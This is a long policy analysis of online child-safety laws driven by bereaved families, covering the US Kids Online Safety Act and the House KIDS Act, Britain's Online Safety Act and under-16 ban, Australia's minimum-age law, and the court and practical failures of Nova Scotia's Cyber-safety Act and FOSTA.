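The 2022 bill set a looser duty, requiring platforms to act in the best interests of minors and to prevent physical, emotional, developmental or material harms. It gave some examples of these harms and let every state attorney general enforce the duty. More than 90 civil liberties, LGBTQ and other groups wrote to Congress against the bill that November. They feared an attorney general who regarded material about being gay or transgender as harmful to children could sue platforms for showing it to minors. Their fear grew in 2023, when an interview circulated in which Blackburn named protecting children from "the transgender in this culture" as a priority shortly before discussing KOSA. Blackburn's office denied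 that the bill would target any community.

The sponsors responded in 2023 by replacing the open-ended duty with a fixed list of harms. In February 2024 they tied the duty to design features and took its enforcement away from the states. Several large LGBTQ organisations, including GLAAD and the Trevor Project, then dropped their opposition. The 2025 version added a ban on enforcing the duty based on users' viewpoints, which EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* describes as the key revision. Under the bill, platforms also need not stop minors from deliberately searching for content or from reading about how to prevent the listed harms.

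Data brokers had rewritten Amy Boyer's Law to protect their own business, whereas KOSA's best-known revisions responded to concerns about other vulnerable children. These revisions mostly limited the government's power to enforce the bill. The ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology still objected after the changes.

### The House says no, then writes its own bill

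The Senate passed KOSA in July 2024, together with a children's privacy bill, but the House never voted on it. Speaker Mike Johnson called it "overbroad" and said Congress had to avoid opening the door to violations of free speech. The bill expired at the end of the year, and Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced it in May 2025. This time the Senate leaders of both parties were among the first co-sponsors.

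In March 2026 a House committee approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which combined 12 bills, including a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Only Republicans voted for it. Democrats objected mainly because the bill would have preempted many state laws on children's safety. The American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association, argued in *OPPOSE H.R. 7757* (2026) that the bill would gut stronger state policies. Its members also had a professional interest, since they represent people who sue technology companies.

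The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then negotiated a compromise. The House passed it on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). House leaders had used the same expedited procedure as for the Ryan Haight Act. That procedure requires a two-thirds majority, which the bill cleared by 11 votes.

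The two bills now look like this, based mostly on the comparison in the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026):

| | Senate bill, as amended in August 2026 | KOSA section of the House's KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom does it protect?** | People under 17 | People under 17 |
| **Which harms count?** | The House's four, plus eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behaviour, some depression and anxiety, and compulsive use | Severe threats of physical violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and financial deception |
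| **Whom does it bind?** | Social media, online games, messaging and video streaming | Mainly social media; other parts of the Act cover games and chatbots |
| **What general standard applies?** | Reasonable care in designing features | Reasonable policies, practices and procedures |
| **When does a company "know" a user is a minor?** | When objective circumstances fairly imply it | When it knew or should have known |

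Both bills apply before harm occurs and add specific safeguards and parental controls to the general standard. The House version is stricter in places. It has detailed rules on direct messages and gives every platform 10 days to answer a report of harm, while the Senate bill gives smaller platforms 21 days.

Under the House bill, which requires reasonable policies, a company could probably comply by showing that it had a sensible written policy on drug dealing and that its staff enforced it. The Senate bill, which requires reasonable care, would also let the FTC ask whether the company should have built the feature that way. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) cites an industry source who said that companies were more used to the House's standard and that the duty of care was less tested. Companies in Britain already have duties of this kind.

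### What the parents won and lost

The clearest gain was on state law. The March text would have preempted state rules covering similar ground, but the version that passed sets minimum requirements, so states can go further and even adopt their own duty of care. The Record credits bereaved parents with a pivotal role in those talks. It also says preemption was removed, which is slightly too strong, because the Act would still override a state law that conflicts with it.

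They also won on the knowledge standard. House Republicans had wanted a standard of actual knowledge or willful disregard but accepted "should have known" for the KOSA and privacy sections. Josh Golin, Fairplay's director, told The Record that the older test had let platforms illegally collect data from children under 13 because those children claimed to be older. Bernard (2026) notes in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* that the weaker standard remains in the package's market research and data broker sections.

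Privacy groups object that both bills would encourage age checks. The bills state that they do not require age verification, but a company that can be liable for what it should have known has a good reason to check its users' ages. Joe Mullin of the EFF expects platforms to rely on identity documents, face scans and systems that guess age from behaviour, which would affect adults as well.

The House bill leaves out the duty of care that the parents wanted and most of the harms to mental health. Its list of harms does not mention suicide or eating disorders. It covers threats of physical violence, but much of the bullying that drives teenagers to despair contains no such threat. Some of the parents who helped to improve the bill lost children to harms that it does not list. The Act would still require platforms to let minors limit features that encourage compulsive use, which may indirectly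 help some children at risk of the omitted harms.

Advocates disagreed about whether to accept this. Fifteen children's and medical groups wrote to the committee in support of the KIDS Act, while Blackburn and Blumenthal called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability". Pallone told parents that the bill was a floor. Such a compromise could protect some children soon but could also reduce the pressure on Congress to do more, and nobody can know in advance which effect would be larger.

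### Design or speech?

According to Zweifel-Keegan's *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*, House negotiators dropped the duty because they feared it would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The 48-hour rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act raises the same worry, that platforms would remove too much out of caution. But a cause of depression is much harder to recognise than an intimate image, and a platform cannot easily tell which post will harm which teenager. It might stop recommending anything about a risky subject such as anorexia, including posts about recovery.

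The vagueness of "reasonable" adds to the concern. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has taken no position on the bill, told The Record that who decides what is reasonable can change with each administration.

Blumenthal replies that KOSA is "content neutral" because it regulates design, and that it would not let the FTC or state attorneys general sue over speech. Infinite scrolling, for example, works the same way whatever is on the screen. The bill's ban on viewpoint-based enforcement and its protection for deliberate searches also support his argument.

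The strength of each side's case depends on the harm. A rule against features that cause compulsive use can apply mostly regardless of what people are watching. A rule about eating disorders is harder to separate from content, because a recommendation system probably contributes to them mainly through what it recommends. The ban on viewpoint-based enforcement doesn't fully solve this, since a regulator could treat all posts about dieting as risky without favouring any opinion about dieting.

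Courts have not settled how to treat such rules, and rulings on state children's safety laws have differed. According to the Congressional Research Service, a design rule may face strict scrutiny if it depends on content, a less demanding test if it is content-neutral, and little First Amendment scrutiny if it does not restrict speech.

Removing the duty did not satisfy the House bill's free-speech critics either. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, called the bill an improvement on the Senate's but said it had "the same constitutional shortcomings". The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said it would give officials unprecedented power over the internet. If these groups are right, courts could still strike down the House bill even though it drops the parents' main demand.

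### Families in court

While Congress debated, families also sued. Courts grouped thousands of claims against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube into two large proceedings, one in federal court and one in California state court. Because Section 230 shields the companies from most claims over users' posts, the families' lawyers argued that the products themselves were defective because their features kept children using them compulsively. Judges let many of those claims proceed.

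The first verdicts came in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. The state's attorney general had brought the case, which concerned the company's claims about safety and the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, said they would appeal.

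Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so the Los Angeles jury applied much the same idea that the House had refused to write into federal law. A verdict is narrower than a statute because it compensates one person after the harm, and the next jury may disagree. But thousands of similar claims could cost the companies more than FTC penalties, and trials can reveal internal documents like those Haugen had to leak.

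Senator Maria Cantwell said days before the House vote that the KIDS Act would have prevented the California cases, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*. The text that passed does not seem to support her claim, because it expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law, and negligence is a tort. The New Mexico case is less certain because consumer protection law is not on that list, though a separate exception for state laws that give minors greater protection might cover it. Companies could still tell a jury that they had followed the federal standard, which would make some cases harder for plaintiffs to win.

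Arbitration agreements keep some families from reaching a jury. At a Senate hearing in November 2026 on the gaming platform Roblox, Senator Josh Hawley said the company's terms forced child victims of sexual exploitation into private arbitration. Roblox replied that a company's legal position on arbitration does not measure its safety record. Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin had introduced a bill the day before to stop companies from enforcing such agreements when a minor is harmed online.

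### The position in December 2026

Cruz's committee approved KOSA on 5 August by a unanimous voice vote. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) describes how parents held placards showing their dead children and one senator asked whether they could stand and say the children's names. On 30 September Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, one of the three senators who had voted against it in 2024, objected. *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes him calling the bill "a Pandora's box of unintended consequences".

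With 76 co-sponsors, KOSA almost certainly has the votes to pass the Senate, but the majority leader, John Thune, has not set aside the several days of debate it needs. Thune was one of the bill's first co-sponsors in 2025. The House would also have to agree, and Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that members of each chamber regard the duty of care as non-negotiable. Representative Erin Houchin wants the final package to set a minimum age for social media, which neither bill does.

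The White House has worked with Blackburn on a deal that would combine KOSA with preemption of some state AI laws. Axios reports that any serious attempt at such preemption would need child safety measures to have a chance. The parents' popularity is useful to people with other aims, as Amy Boyer's name was, although Blackburn has insisted that any deal include the duty of care.

By early December, nearly five years after the first version of KOSA, neither it nor the KIDS Act had become law, and both will expire with this Congress in early January 2027. Another, narrower bill by Hawley and Durbin may have better prospects. It would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that senators have put the bill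 into a proposed amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year.

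## Bereaved families and online safety law in Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia have passed broader online safety laws than American parents have persuaded Congress to pass. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce a long list of risks. Since December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Bereaved families campaigned for both laws, but British academics and officials had designed much of the Online Safety Act before the best-known family spoke publicly. British families later disagreed about whether Britain should copy Australia's law.

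### Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in November 2017. In the six months before her death she saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram. Malay Mail (2023) reports that 2,100 of them, more than eleven a day, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Her father, Ian, said in January 2019 that social media was partly to blame, according to Press Gazette. The family set up a suicide prevention charity, the Molly Rose Foundation.

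In England and Wales, a coroner holds an inquest into a death that may be unnatural to establish how the person died, but may not decide whether anyone is legally liable. Molly's inquest ended on 30 September 2022, almost five years after her death. The senior coroner, Andrew Walker, recorded in his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* that she had harmed herself while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". Algorithms had given her "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which she had not asked for. Some posts romanticised self-harm, and others discouraged talking to people who might have helped.

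Walker thought it likely that this material contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". That is the usual test of causation at an inquest, and a factor can meet it without being the main cause. The family's statement, in Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety*, claimed that platforms had been "formally held responsible for the death of a child", though an inquest can't hold them responsible. The finding was still unusually strong evidence in a debate that relies mostly on surveys and averages, because it concerned one child and the actual posts she had seen.

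### What was already planned

Woods and Perrin (2019), in *Online harm reduction*, give a timeline of British policy up to early 2019. Adding the family's story and the later steps gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2017 | The Conservative manifesto proposes a code of practice for social media |
| October 2017 | A government green paper lists online harms |
| November 2017 | Molly Russell dies |
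| Early 2018 | Woods and Perrin propose a statutory duty of care |
| May 2018 | The government signals that it will bring in new laws |
| January 2019 | Ian Russell publicly blames social media |
| April 2019 | A white paper proposes a duty of care and a regulator |
| March 2022 | The government introduces the Online Safety Bill |
| September 2022 | The inquest ends |
| October 2023 | The Online Safety Act becomes law |

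Lorna Woods is a professor of internet law, and William Perrin is a former official who helped create Ofcom, the communications regulator. They had started with a different group of victims, working with the MP Anna Turley in 2016 on a bill prompted by online abuse of women in public life.

Their proposal treats a social media company like the owner of a building. British law has long required employers and occupiers of property to look after people on their premises, without listing every possible accident. A platform would likewise have to protect people from reasonably foreseeable harm arising from its service. As pollution regulators do, the regulator would agree tests for a harm with the company, the company would spend money on reducing it, and they would test again. Individuals could not sue under the duty.

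Woods and Perrin also answered the complaint that nobody had proved social media causes harm. They argued that online services change too fast for long-term trials and relied on the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act on good but inconclusive evidence. By March 2019 two parliamentary committees, the UK's chief medical officers and the Labour Party, among others, had endorsed a duty of care.

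The UK government's *UK to introduce world first online safety laws*, published with the white paper that April, promised a mandatory duty of care and an independent regulator. Carnegie UK Trust, which supported Woods and Perrin's work, says the government took up their approach. The trust has an interest in claiming credit, but the dates and wording support its claim. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready when the issue gained public attention.

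### What the Russell family changed

Lawyers writing on JD Supra thought the white paper responded most immediately to Molly's death and to the Christchurch mosque attack of March 2019, which the gunman livestreamed on Facebook. These events can explain the white paper's urgency but not its plan. Ian Russell's campaign probably also shifted the emphasis towards children and self-harm, whereas Woods and Perrin's list of harms had included misogyny, economic harm and threats to democracy.

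The inquest may have mattered more than the early publicity. Ministers had paused the bill in July 2022 while the Conservatives chose a new leader, and its future was uncertain. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Senior Coroner Andrew Walker Issues His Report To Prevent Future Deaths* urged Parliament to pass it without delay, saying "it doesn't have to be perfect". That November the government dropped the bill's duties on lawful content harmful to adults, which free-speech critics had attacked, but kept the duties on content harmful to children. It also promised to make encouraging self-harm a crime and mentioned Molly's case, although the Law Commission had already recommended this in 2021.

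The family's case seems to have helped keep the bill moving and protect its provisions on children more than it shaped the bill's design. Walker's main recommendation, an independent regulator, was already in the bill. He also asked the government to consider parents' access to material a child had viewed and the retention of that material, two issues that families would pursue for several more years.

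The bill was introduced about four years and four months after Molly Russell's death and became law 19 months later. Woods and Perrin had warned in 2019 that the harms might be out of control if the government waited three or four years. The Act's main protections for children took effect in July 2025, more than six years after that warning.

### What the Act requires

Woodhouse (2026), in *Proposals to ban social media for children*, a briefing for MPs, describes the main duties. An app for sharing photographs would have to go through roughly these steps:

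1. **Assess the risk of illegal content.** The company works out how people might use the app for crimes such as terrorism, child sexual abuse or drug dealing.
2. **Reduce that risk.** It needs systems to make such use less likely and to remove illegal content when it appears. These duties have applied since March 2025.
3. **Decide whether children are likely to use the app.** If they are, it must separately assess the risks to them, including risks from its own recommendations.
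4. **Protect children from harmful content that is legal for adults.** The strictest duty covers pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, which no child should encounter. For bullying and serious violence, the protection can vary with the child's age.
5. **Check ages where necessary.** A box asking for a date of birth is not enough to keep children away from pornography.

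Ofcom publishes codes that describe suitable measures, and a company that follows them counts as having complied. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

On the five questions about breadth, the Act is broad in whom it protects and whom it binds. It applies before harm occurs and relies on the general standard that measures be proportionate to the risk. The list of harms is long, and for children it is partly open, because platforms must also protect them from any unlisted kind of content that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. But the children's duties deal mainly with kinds of content and much less with compulsive use, which the American Senate bill lists as a harm. British parents soon began to demand action on compulsive use too.

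#### Ofcom's fines

Woodhouse's account of enforcement runs to early February 2026. By then, Ofcom had fined AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography websites, £1 million for weak age checks and £50,000 for ignoring requests for information. It had also fined Itai Tech, which runs a nudification site, £55,000 for similar failings, and the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering a request. None of these is a mainstream social network, and none of the fines concerned an algorithm recommending self-harm posts to a child, as happened in Molly's case.

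Ofcom had larger cases under way. In January it had opened an investigation into X over Grok's sexualised images, and it was also investigating a suicide forum that it believed people in Britain could still reach despite a block. But by June, when the technology secretary asked Ofcom for an urgent review of its ability to enforce the law, many parents had already stopped waiting for it to act.

### A dead child's data

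Ellen Roome won a much narrower change. Her 14-year-old son, Jools Sweeney, died in April 2022, and she believes he was attempting an online challenge. Hansard's *Children's Social Media Accounts* (2025), the record of a debate on her petition, describes her campaign to see his social media data and to spare other parents the same struggle.

Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand information about a dead child's use of a platform on behalf of a coroner, a power that Ian Russell and other bereaved parents had campaigned for. This doesn't help if the company has already deleted the data, so the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets Ofcom order a company to keep the data when a coroner asks. But a coroner may not suspect that social media played a part until months after the death, and the data may be gone by then.

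Roome wanted companies to preserve the data automatically, a proposal she called Jools' Law. In February 2026, MPs submitted a motion welcoming the government's decision to adopt the proposal's principles (UK Parliament, 2026).

Jools' Law requires companies to keep one kind of record, and only after a child has died. This narrow scope made it easy to accept, because keeping files costs companies little and does not restrict anybody's speech. The law could still have wider effects, because people can learn from the data, as they can from a breach notification letter, that they have been harmed and by whom. Walker could not have described Molly's "binge periods" without such data.

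In a November 2025 letter, the Molly Rose Foundation (2025) urged ministers to extend a proposed duty of candour to technology companies, which would then have to volunteer anything relevant to an inquest. The foundation complained that platforms still gained more by delaying than by cooperating.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia began with a simple rule and passed it very quickly, whereas Britain spent years developing a general duty. In May 2024 News Corp's Australian newspapers launched a campaign called Let Them Be Kids. The same month, the radio presenter Michael Wipfli helped to start 36 Months, named after the time between 13, the usual minimum age for an account, and 16. Bereaved parents joined in, including Emma Mason, whose 15-year-old daughter Tilly died in 2022 after being bullied online.

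The newspapers had their own financial interest, because Meta had announced in March 2024 that it would stop paying Australian publishers for news. This helps to explain why such a powerful publisher was so keen to publicise the parents' case, though it doesn't make that case any weaker.

Politicians were already competing to act. South Australia's premier had asked a former chief justice to draft a state law, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a national one in September 2024. In October, more than 140 academics and other experts signed an open letter against a ban. The government introduced its bill on 21 November, a Senate committee gave the public about one day to comment, and Parliament passed the bill on 29 November.

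Platforms must take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from creating or keeping accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and parents cannot consent on a child's behalf. The law is broad in that nobody has to show that a post or feature caused a particular harm. But it only requires platforms to keep younger children out, and does nothing to make the service safer for a 16-year-old. The Australian government announced separate plans for a digital duty of care the same month.

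#### The first results

The rule took effect on 10 December 2025. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2026 that companies had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts belonging to under-16s. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many must have had several accounts, and some accounts were probably inactive. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media.

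A child can evade the rule by lying about their age, borrowing an adult's account or moving to a service the law doesn't cover. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Social media bans are the wrong approach for children* (2026) pointed out that Australia had left out Discord, Roblox and AI chatbots, and that TikTok's parent company had set up new products that children could use. The British government later said it would learn from Australia by requiring stronger age checks, which suggests it considered the Australian ones too easy to bypass.

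The law requires an independent review within two years of the start date. Until researchers have followed children for longer, neither side can say much about the law's effect on sleep, bullying or suicide. The effect on suicide will be especially hard to assess because suicides at that age are rare, so the annual number varies a good deal by chance.

### Why these parliaments went further

The US Kids Online Safety Act expired in 2024 because House leaders never scheduled a vote. A government bill is much less likely to fail this way in a parliamentary system, where the government usually has a majority in the lower house and controls most of its timetable. Once Australian ministers wanted a minimum age for social media and the opposition agreed, few people could block it.

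Opponents of online safety laws also have weaker free-speech grounds for challenging them. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, though they can quash regulations made under one. Australia's constitution protects only an implied freedom of political communication. Both countries also already had a regulator that could administer the new laws.

But government control does not guarantee a law. Canada has a similar system, and its Online Harms Act died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. A government with a majority can also decline to back a proposal. In 2025 more than 132,000 people signed a British petition for a minimum age of 16, and ministers replied that they were not inclined to support one.

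### Parents for and against a ban

Esther Ghey has been one of the most prominent campaigners for a British ban. Two teenagers murdered her 16-year-old daughter, Brianna, in 2023. In January 2026, Ghey wrote to the prime minister that Brianna had been addicted to social media, and that harmful content had significantly worsened her eating disorder and self-harm. Roome also supports a ban, so she has campaigned for both a very narrow rule and a very broad one.

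Newswav's *Bereaved parents urge MPs to support social media ban for under-16s* reports a letter that Roome led. Its signatories included Ghey, George Nicolaou, whose son Christoforos died at 15, and Hollie Dance, whose son Archie Battersbee died at 12. They argued that every delay gave technology companies another chance to weaken reforms "behind closed doors" while children remained exposed. Ruth Moss, whose daughter Sophie killed herself at 13, also signed a letter supporting the ban, according to LBC.

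Ian Russell opposes a social media ban for under-16s. In *Molly Russell's dad against under-16s social media ban*, Thomas (2026) quotes him asking the government to enforce existing law instead of using "sledgehammer techniques like bans". That same month, 42 charities, experts and bereaved families signed the Molly Rose Foundation's *Joint statement from children’s and online safety organisations, experts and bereaved families* (2026). The signatories included the children's charity NSPCC, Mia Janin's father Mariano, and Murray Dowey's parents Ros and Mark.

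The signatories argued that a ban would give parents a false sense of safety, because children and the people who prey on them would move to other services. They also said that children would meet all the risks at once when they turned 16, and that some, including gay and autistic teenagers, would lose support they can't easily find elsewhere. They wanted a minimum age of 13 to be strictly enforced for personalised services, including games and AI chatbots, with higher age limits for risky features, similar to film ratings.

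Supporters and opponents of a ban can both point to cases that help their argument. A ban on accounts would not have covered Murray Dowey, who was 16 when he died after criminals blackmailed him over intimate pictures. But Brianna Ghey's problems began at 14, according to her mother, and a ban might have kept her off the platforms at that age. The parents' views also don't depend simply on what happened to their children. Molly Russell's father has opposed a ban, although she was 14 and saw the kind of material that its supporters want to keep from children.

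Both groups believe that the companies have failed, but they disagree mainly about whether Ofcom can force platforms to become safe fairly soon. If it can, a ban deprives children of something useful and takes pressure off the companies. If it can't, parents who support a ban have a strong case for keeping children off the platforms in the meantime. Ofcom's record by early 2026 gave these parents some reason to doubt that it could.

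### What Britain decided in 2026

On 21 January 2026 the House of Lords voted by a majority of 111 for an amendment from Lord Nash, a Conservative, that added a ban to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. The government then had the House of Commons replace the ban, by a majority of 134, with a flexible power to act later. The next day 22 parents of 16 teenagers who had killed themselves accused the prime minister, Keir Starmer, of lacking courage, according to Newswav.

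The House of Lords repeatedly sent the ban on social media for under-16s back to the Commons. LBC's *Social media platforms to face ‘some form of age limit or restriction’* (2026) reports that MPs had rejected it three times by 27 April, when a minister committed the government to some restriction. Pressure from the Lords, where the government has no majority, had helped turn an open question into a promise. The bill became law on 29 April. *UK under-16 social media ban* (Constantin, 2026) explains that it lets ministers set age limits by regulation, without a new Act each time.

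A public consultation drew more than 116,000 responses, and 89 percent of the parents who replied supported a minimum age. That figure overstates support among parents generally, because people with strong views are more likely to reply, but ministers could hardly ignore it. Starmer was also fighting to stay in office and needed a popular policy.

On 15 June the UK government announced a social media ban for under-16s, based on the Australian model (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*, 2026). Ghey said the ban could save many children's lives (Barral, *UK Under-16 Social media ban*, 2026). Ian Russell had called the rush to announce it "deplorable" the day before (The Independent, *Molly Russell’s father says rushing through social media ban for under-16s*, 2026).

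Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, kept the policy. The regulations went to Parliament on 8 December and would take effect on 26 May 2027, but both Houses still have to approve them, as EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026) notes. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) sets out which platforms they would cover. Users must be able to see other people's posts, and the service must meet one of two conditions:

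- It has an infinite feed.
- It prominently lets users interact with each other and uses features that encourage them to keep going, such as visible likes, disappearing stories or recommendation algorithms.

The government expects this to include Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Discord, but not messaging apps. Ofcom is due to name the large services by 7 May. Ministers plan further rules by then. These would restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s on any service that offers these features, including games, unless the company can show that children can use them safely.

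*Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026) reports that a platform could escape the ban by removing the features that trigger it, for example by replacing an infinite feed with a simple one. Anna Sabine, the Liberal Democrats' spokesperson, listed platforms' ability to recategorise themselves as one of the ban's loopholes. This loophole could also be one of the better parts of the policy, because it rewards companies for dropping the designs that families on both sides dislike. Its effect depends largely on whether companies would rather redesign their products or lose their younger users.

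Age checks will be the hardest part of the ban. Ofcom's survey data suggest that about a third of British children aged 8 to 15 who have a profile are already registered as 16 or older, so asking for a date of birth would miss them. Stronger checks mean adults have to prove their age too. Open Rights Group warns in *Social media ban exposes children and adults to new harms* (2026) that this increases the risk of identity theft and data breaches. The group also expects some children to move to places with weaker moderation. According to Slaughter and May, Ofcom accepts that this could happen and has promised to report on it in the ban's first year.

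## How victim-led laws fail in court or in use

British judges cannot strike down the Online Safety Act, so its critics argue mainly about whether it works. Courts in Canada and the United States have struck down several laws meant to protect people online. Other laws have survived in court but gone largely unused, or have hurt some of the people their supporters wanted to help.

### Nova Scotia's Cyber-safety Act

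Rehtaeh Parsons, a 17-year-old from Nova Scotia, died in April 2013 after a suicide attempt. Other teenagers had shared a photograph of what she said was a sexual assault and bullied her over it. Police had not charged anyone. The province's legislators were debating a Cyber-safety Act by 26 April and finished on 10 May, with support from every party. Taylor calls the Act "explicitly an emotional response to a tragic incident" in *Minding the Gap*, a commentary on its later defeat in court.

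The legislators could draw on a February 2012 report by a task force on bullying, which the government had set up after earlier suicides. The report's proposals for new law were about schools, but the Act applied to everybody in the province. It defined cyberbullying as any electronic communication that the sender intended, or should reasonably have expected, to cause fear, humiliation, distress or damage to another person's health, self-esteem or reputation. A victim could ask a justice of the peace for an order to stop it, and the accused person would find out only afterwards.

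The case that ended the Act was a dispute between two former business partners, not teenagers. Giles Crouch and Robert Snell had advised clients on using social media. They fell out and posted barbed remarks about each other, and in December 2014 Crouch obtained an order against Snell. Snell challenged the Act, and in *Crouch v Snell* (2015) Justice Glen McDougall of the Supreme Court of Nova Scotia struck all of it down.

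McDougall had no difficulty finding that Snell had cyberbullied Crouch as the Act defined the word. The trouble was the definition. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects free expression, and a government that limits it has to justify the limit. McDougall went through the standard questions:

1. Was the aim important enough? Yes. Protecting people's reputations and mental well-being was a pressing goal.
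2. Did the method fit the aim? No. The Act kept accused people out of the first hearing even when the victim knew who they were and nothing was urgent.
3. Did the Act restrict expression as little as reasonably possible? No, and here McDougall called it "a colossal failure". It covered private as well as public messages, offered no defences and required no proof of harm. Someone who truthfully complained online about a builder's bad work could have broken it.
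4. Did the benefits outweigh the damage to free expression? No. The province had produced no concrete evidence of the Act's effects.

McDougall thought the definition was too broad but not too vague. He did think the Act was vague in separately requiring the justice of the peace to predict whether the cyberbullying would continue, with no guidance on how to do so. Earlier that year, another judge had tried to save the Act by reading it as covering only malicious messages. McDougall said the wording did not allow that reading, and that the definition would be too broad even with it. The province asked for 12 months to fix the law, and McDougall refused.

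New York's highest court had already rejected a county's cyberbullying law on similar grounds. The court called the law "a criminal prohibition of alarming breadth", according to New York Appellate Digest.

#### The replacement

Nova Scotia's *Intimate Images and Cyber-protection Act* (2017) took effect in July 2018. It applies only if the sender maliciously meant to cause harm or was reckless about the risk. It adds defences such as fair comment and the public interest, and only the province's Supreme Court can make orders under it. It explicitly covers the sharing of intimate images without consent, the abuse that Parsons had suffered.

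Hardly anyone has taken a case to court under Nova Scotia's Intimate Images and Cyber-protection Act. By January 2022 there had been two applications for orders, according to the Government of Nova Scotia's *Province Seeks Feedback on Intimate Images and Cyber-protection Act* (2022). CyberScan, the government unit that helps victims, had worked on 660 cases by then. Under the first Act CyberScan could apply for an order on a victim's behalf, but victims now have to apply themselves. *Deleting Digital Harm* (Dodge, 2021) puts the cost of applying at about $250 before any lawyer's fees. CyberScan's staff remembered about seven people who might have benefited from an order, all of whom found the process too onerous. David Fraser, the lawyer who had defeated the first Act on Snell's behalf, worried that the new one had gone "a little bit too far" the other way.

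The low number of court cases is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. CyberScan's staff recalled seeking only two orders under the old Act, from more than 800 complaints, although a minister said ten cases went to court. Dodge found that most people who contacted the unit wanted help getting a post or picture removed, or someone knowledgeable to talk to. Many feared that a court case would draw more attention to the material. The Government of Nova Scotia's *Review of Intimate Images and Cyber-protection Act Complete* (2022) summarises an official review, which concluded that the new law was meeting its goals but that victims needed a better complaint process.

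### FOSTA

FOSTA, the 2018 law that made an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking, grew out of a failed lawsuit. Three young women sued Backpage, a classified advertising site where traffickers had sold them for sex as teenagers. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected the site and said the women's remedy was legislation. Survivors and their families then lobbied Congress. In September 2017 Yvonne Ambrose testified to a Senate committee about her 16-year-old daughter Desiree, who was murdered by a man who had found her through a Backpage advertisement. The House passed the bill 388 to 25 and the Senate passed it 97 to 2.

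The law made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards that their conduct contributed to sex trafficking. The law also opened websites to more lawsuits and state prosecutions. Supporters said it would give law enforcement the tools to go after sites commonly used for commercial sex, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021).

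Sex workers objected that they used such sites to find and screen clients, and that closing the sites would push them into more dangerous work. The New Republic reports that some trafficking survivors agreed, so victims were divided in this case too.

#### One prosecution

FOSTA required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report on the damages and restitution that victims received. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that prosecutors had charged the crime FOSTA created once, in June 2020, and that no court had awarded damages or restitution under that part of the law. Prosecutors had brought at least 11 cases against operators of sites that advertised commercial sex between 2014 and 2020, mostly under older laws on racketeering and money laundering. They had seized Backpage, the main target of the campaign, five days before FOSTA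 took effect.

Many operators moved their sites abroad after April 2018, and buyers and sellers scattered across dozens of platforms. GAO found that this made evidence harder to gather, but concluded that nobody could separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the Backpage seizure.

Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* says that studies suggest FOSTA probably put sex workers at greater risk, because some lost their online advertising and returned to street work. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a sex workers' group, most of the roughly 100 respondents who worked online reported less stable incomes, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The survey is limited evidence of the law's effects because respondents chose to take part, and some of the harm they described may have come from the loss of the advertising site Backpage rather than from the law.

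Supporters can fairly reply that GAO studied the law early and examined only part of it. Gretta Goodwin of GAO told Filter, in *Federal Watchdog*, that calling FOSTA useless "may be premature" after three years, and that its higher maximum sentence could be a reason to use it. GAO's figures on damages also left out lawsuits under the section that narrowed Section 230. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court let trafficking victims continue a case against Facebook, partly because of FOSTA.

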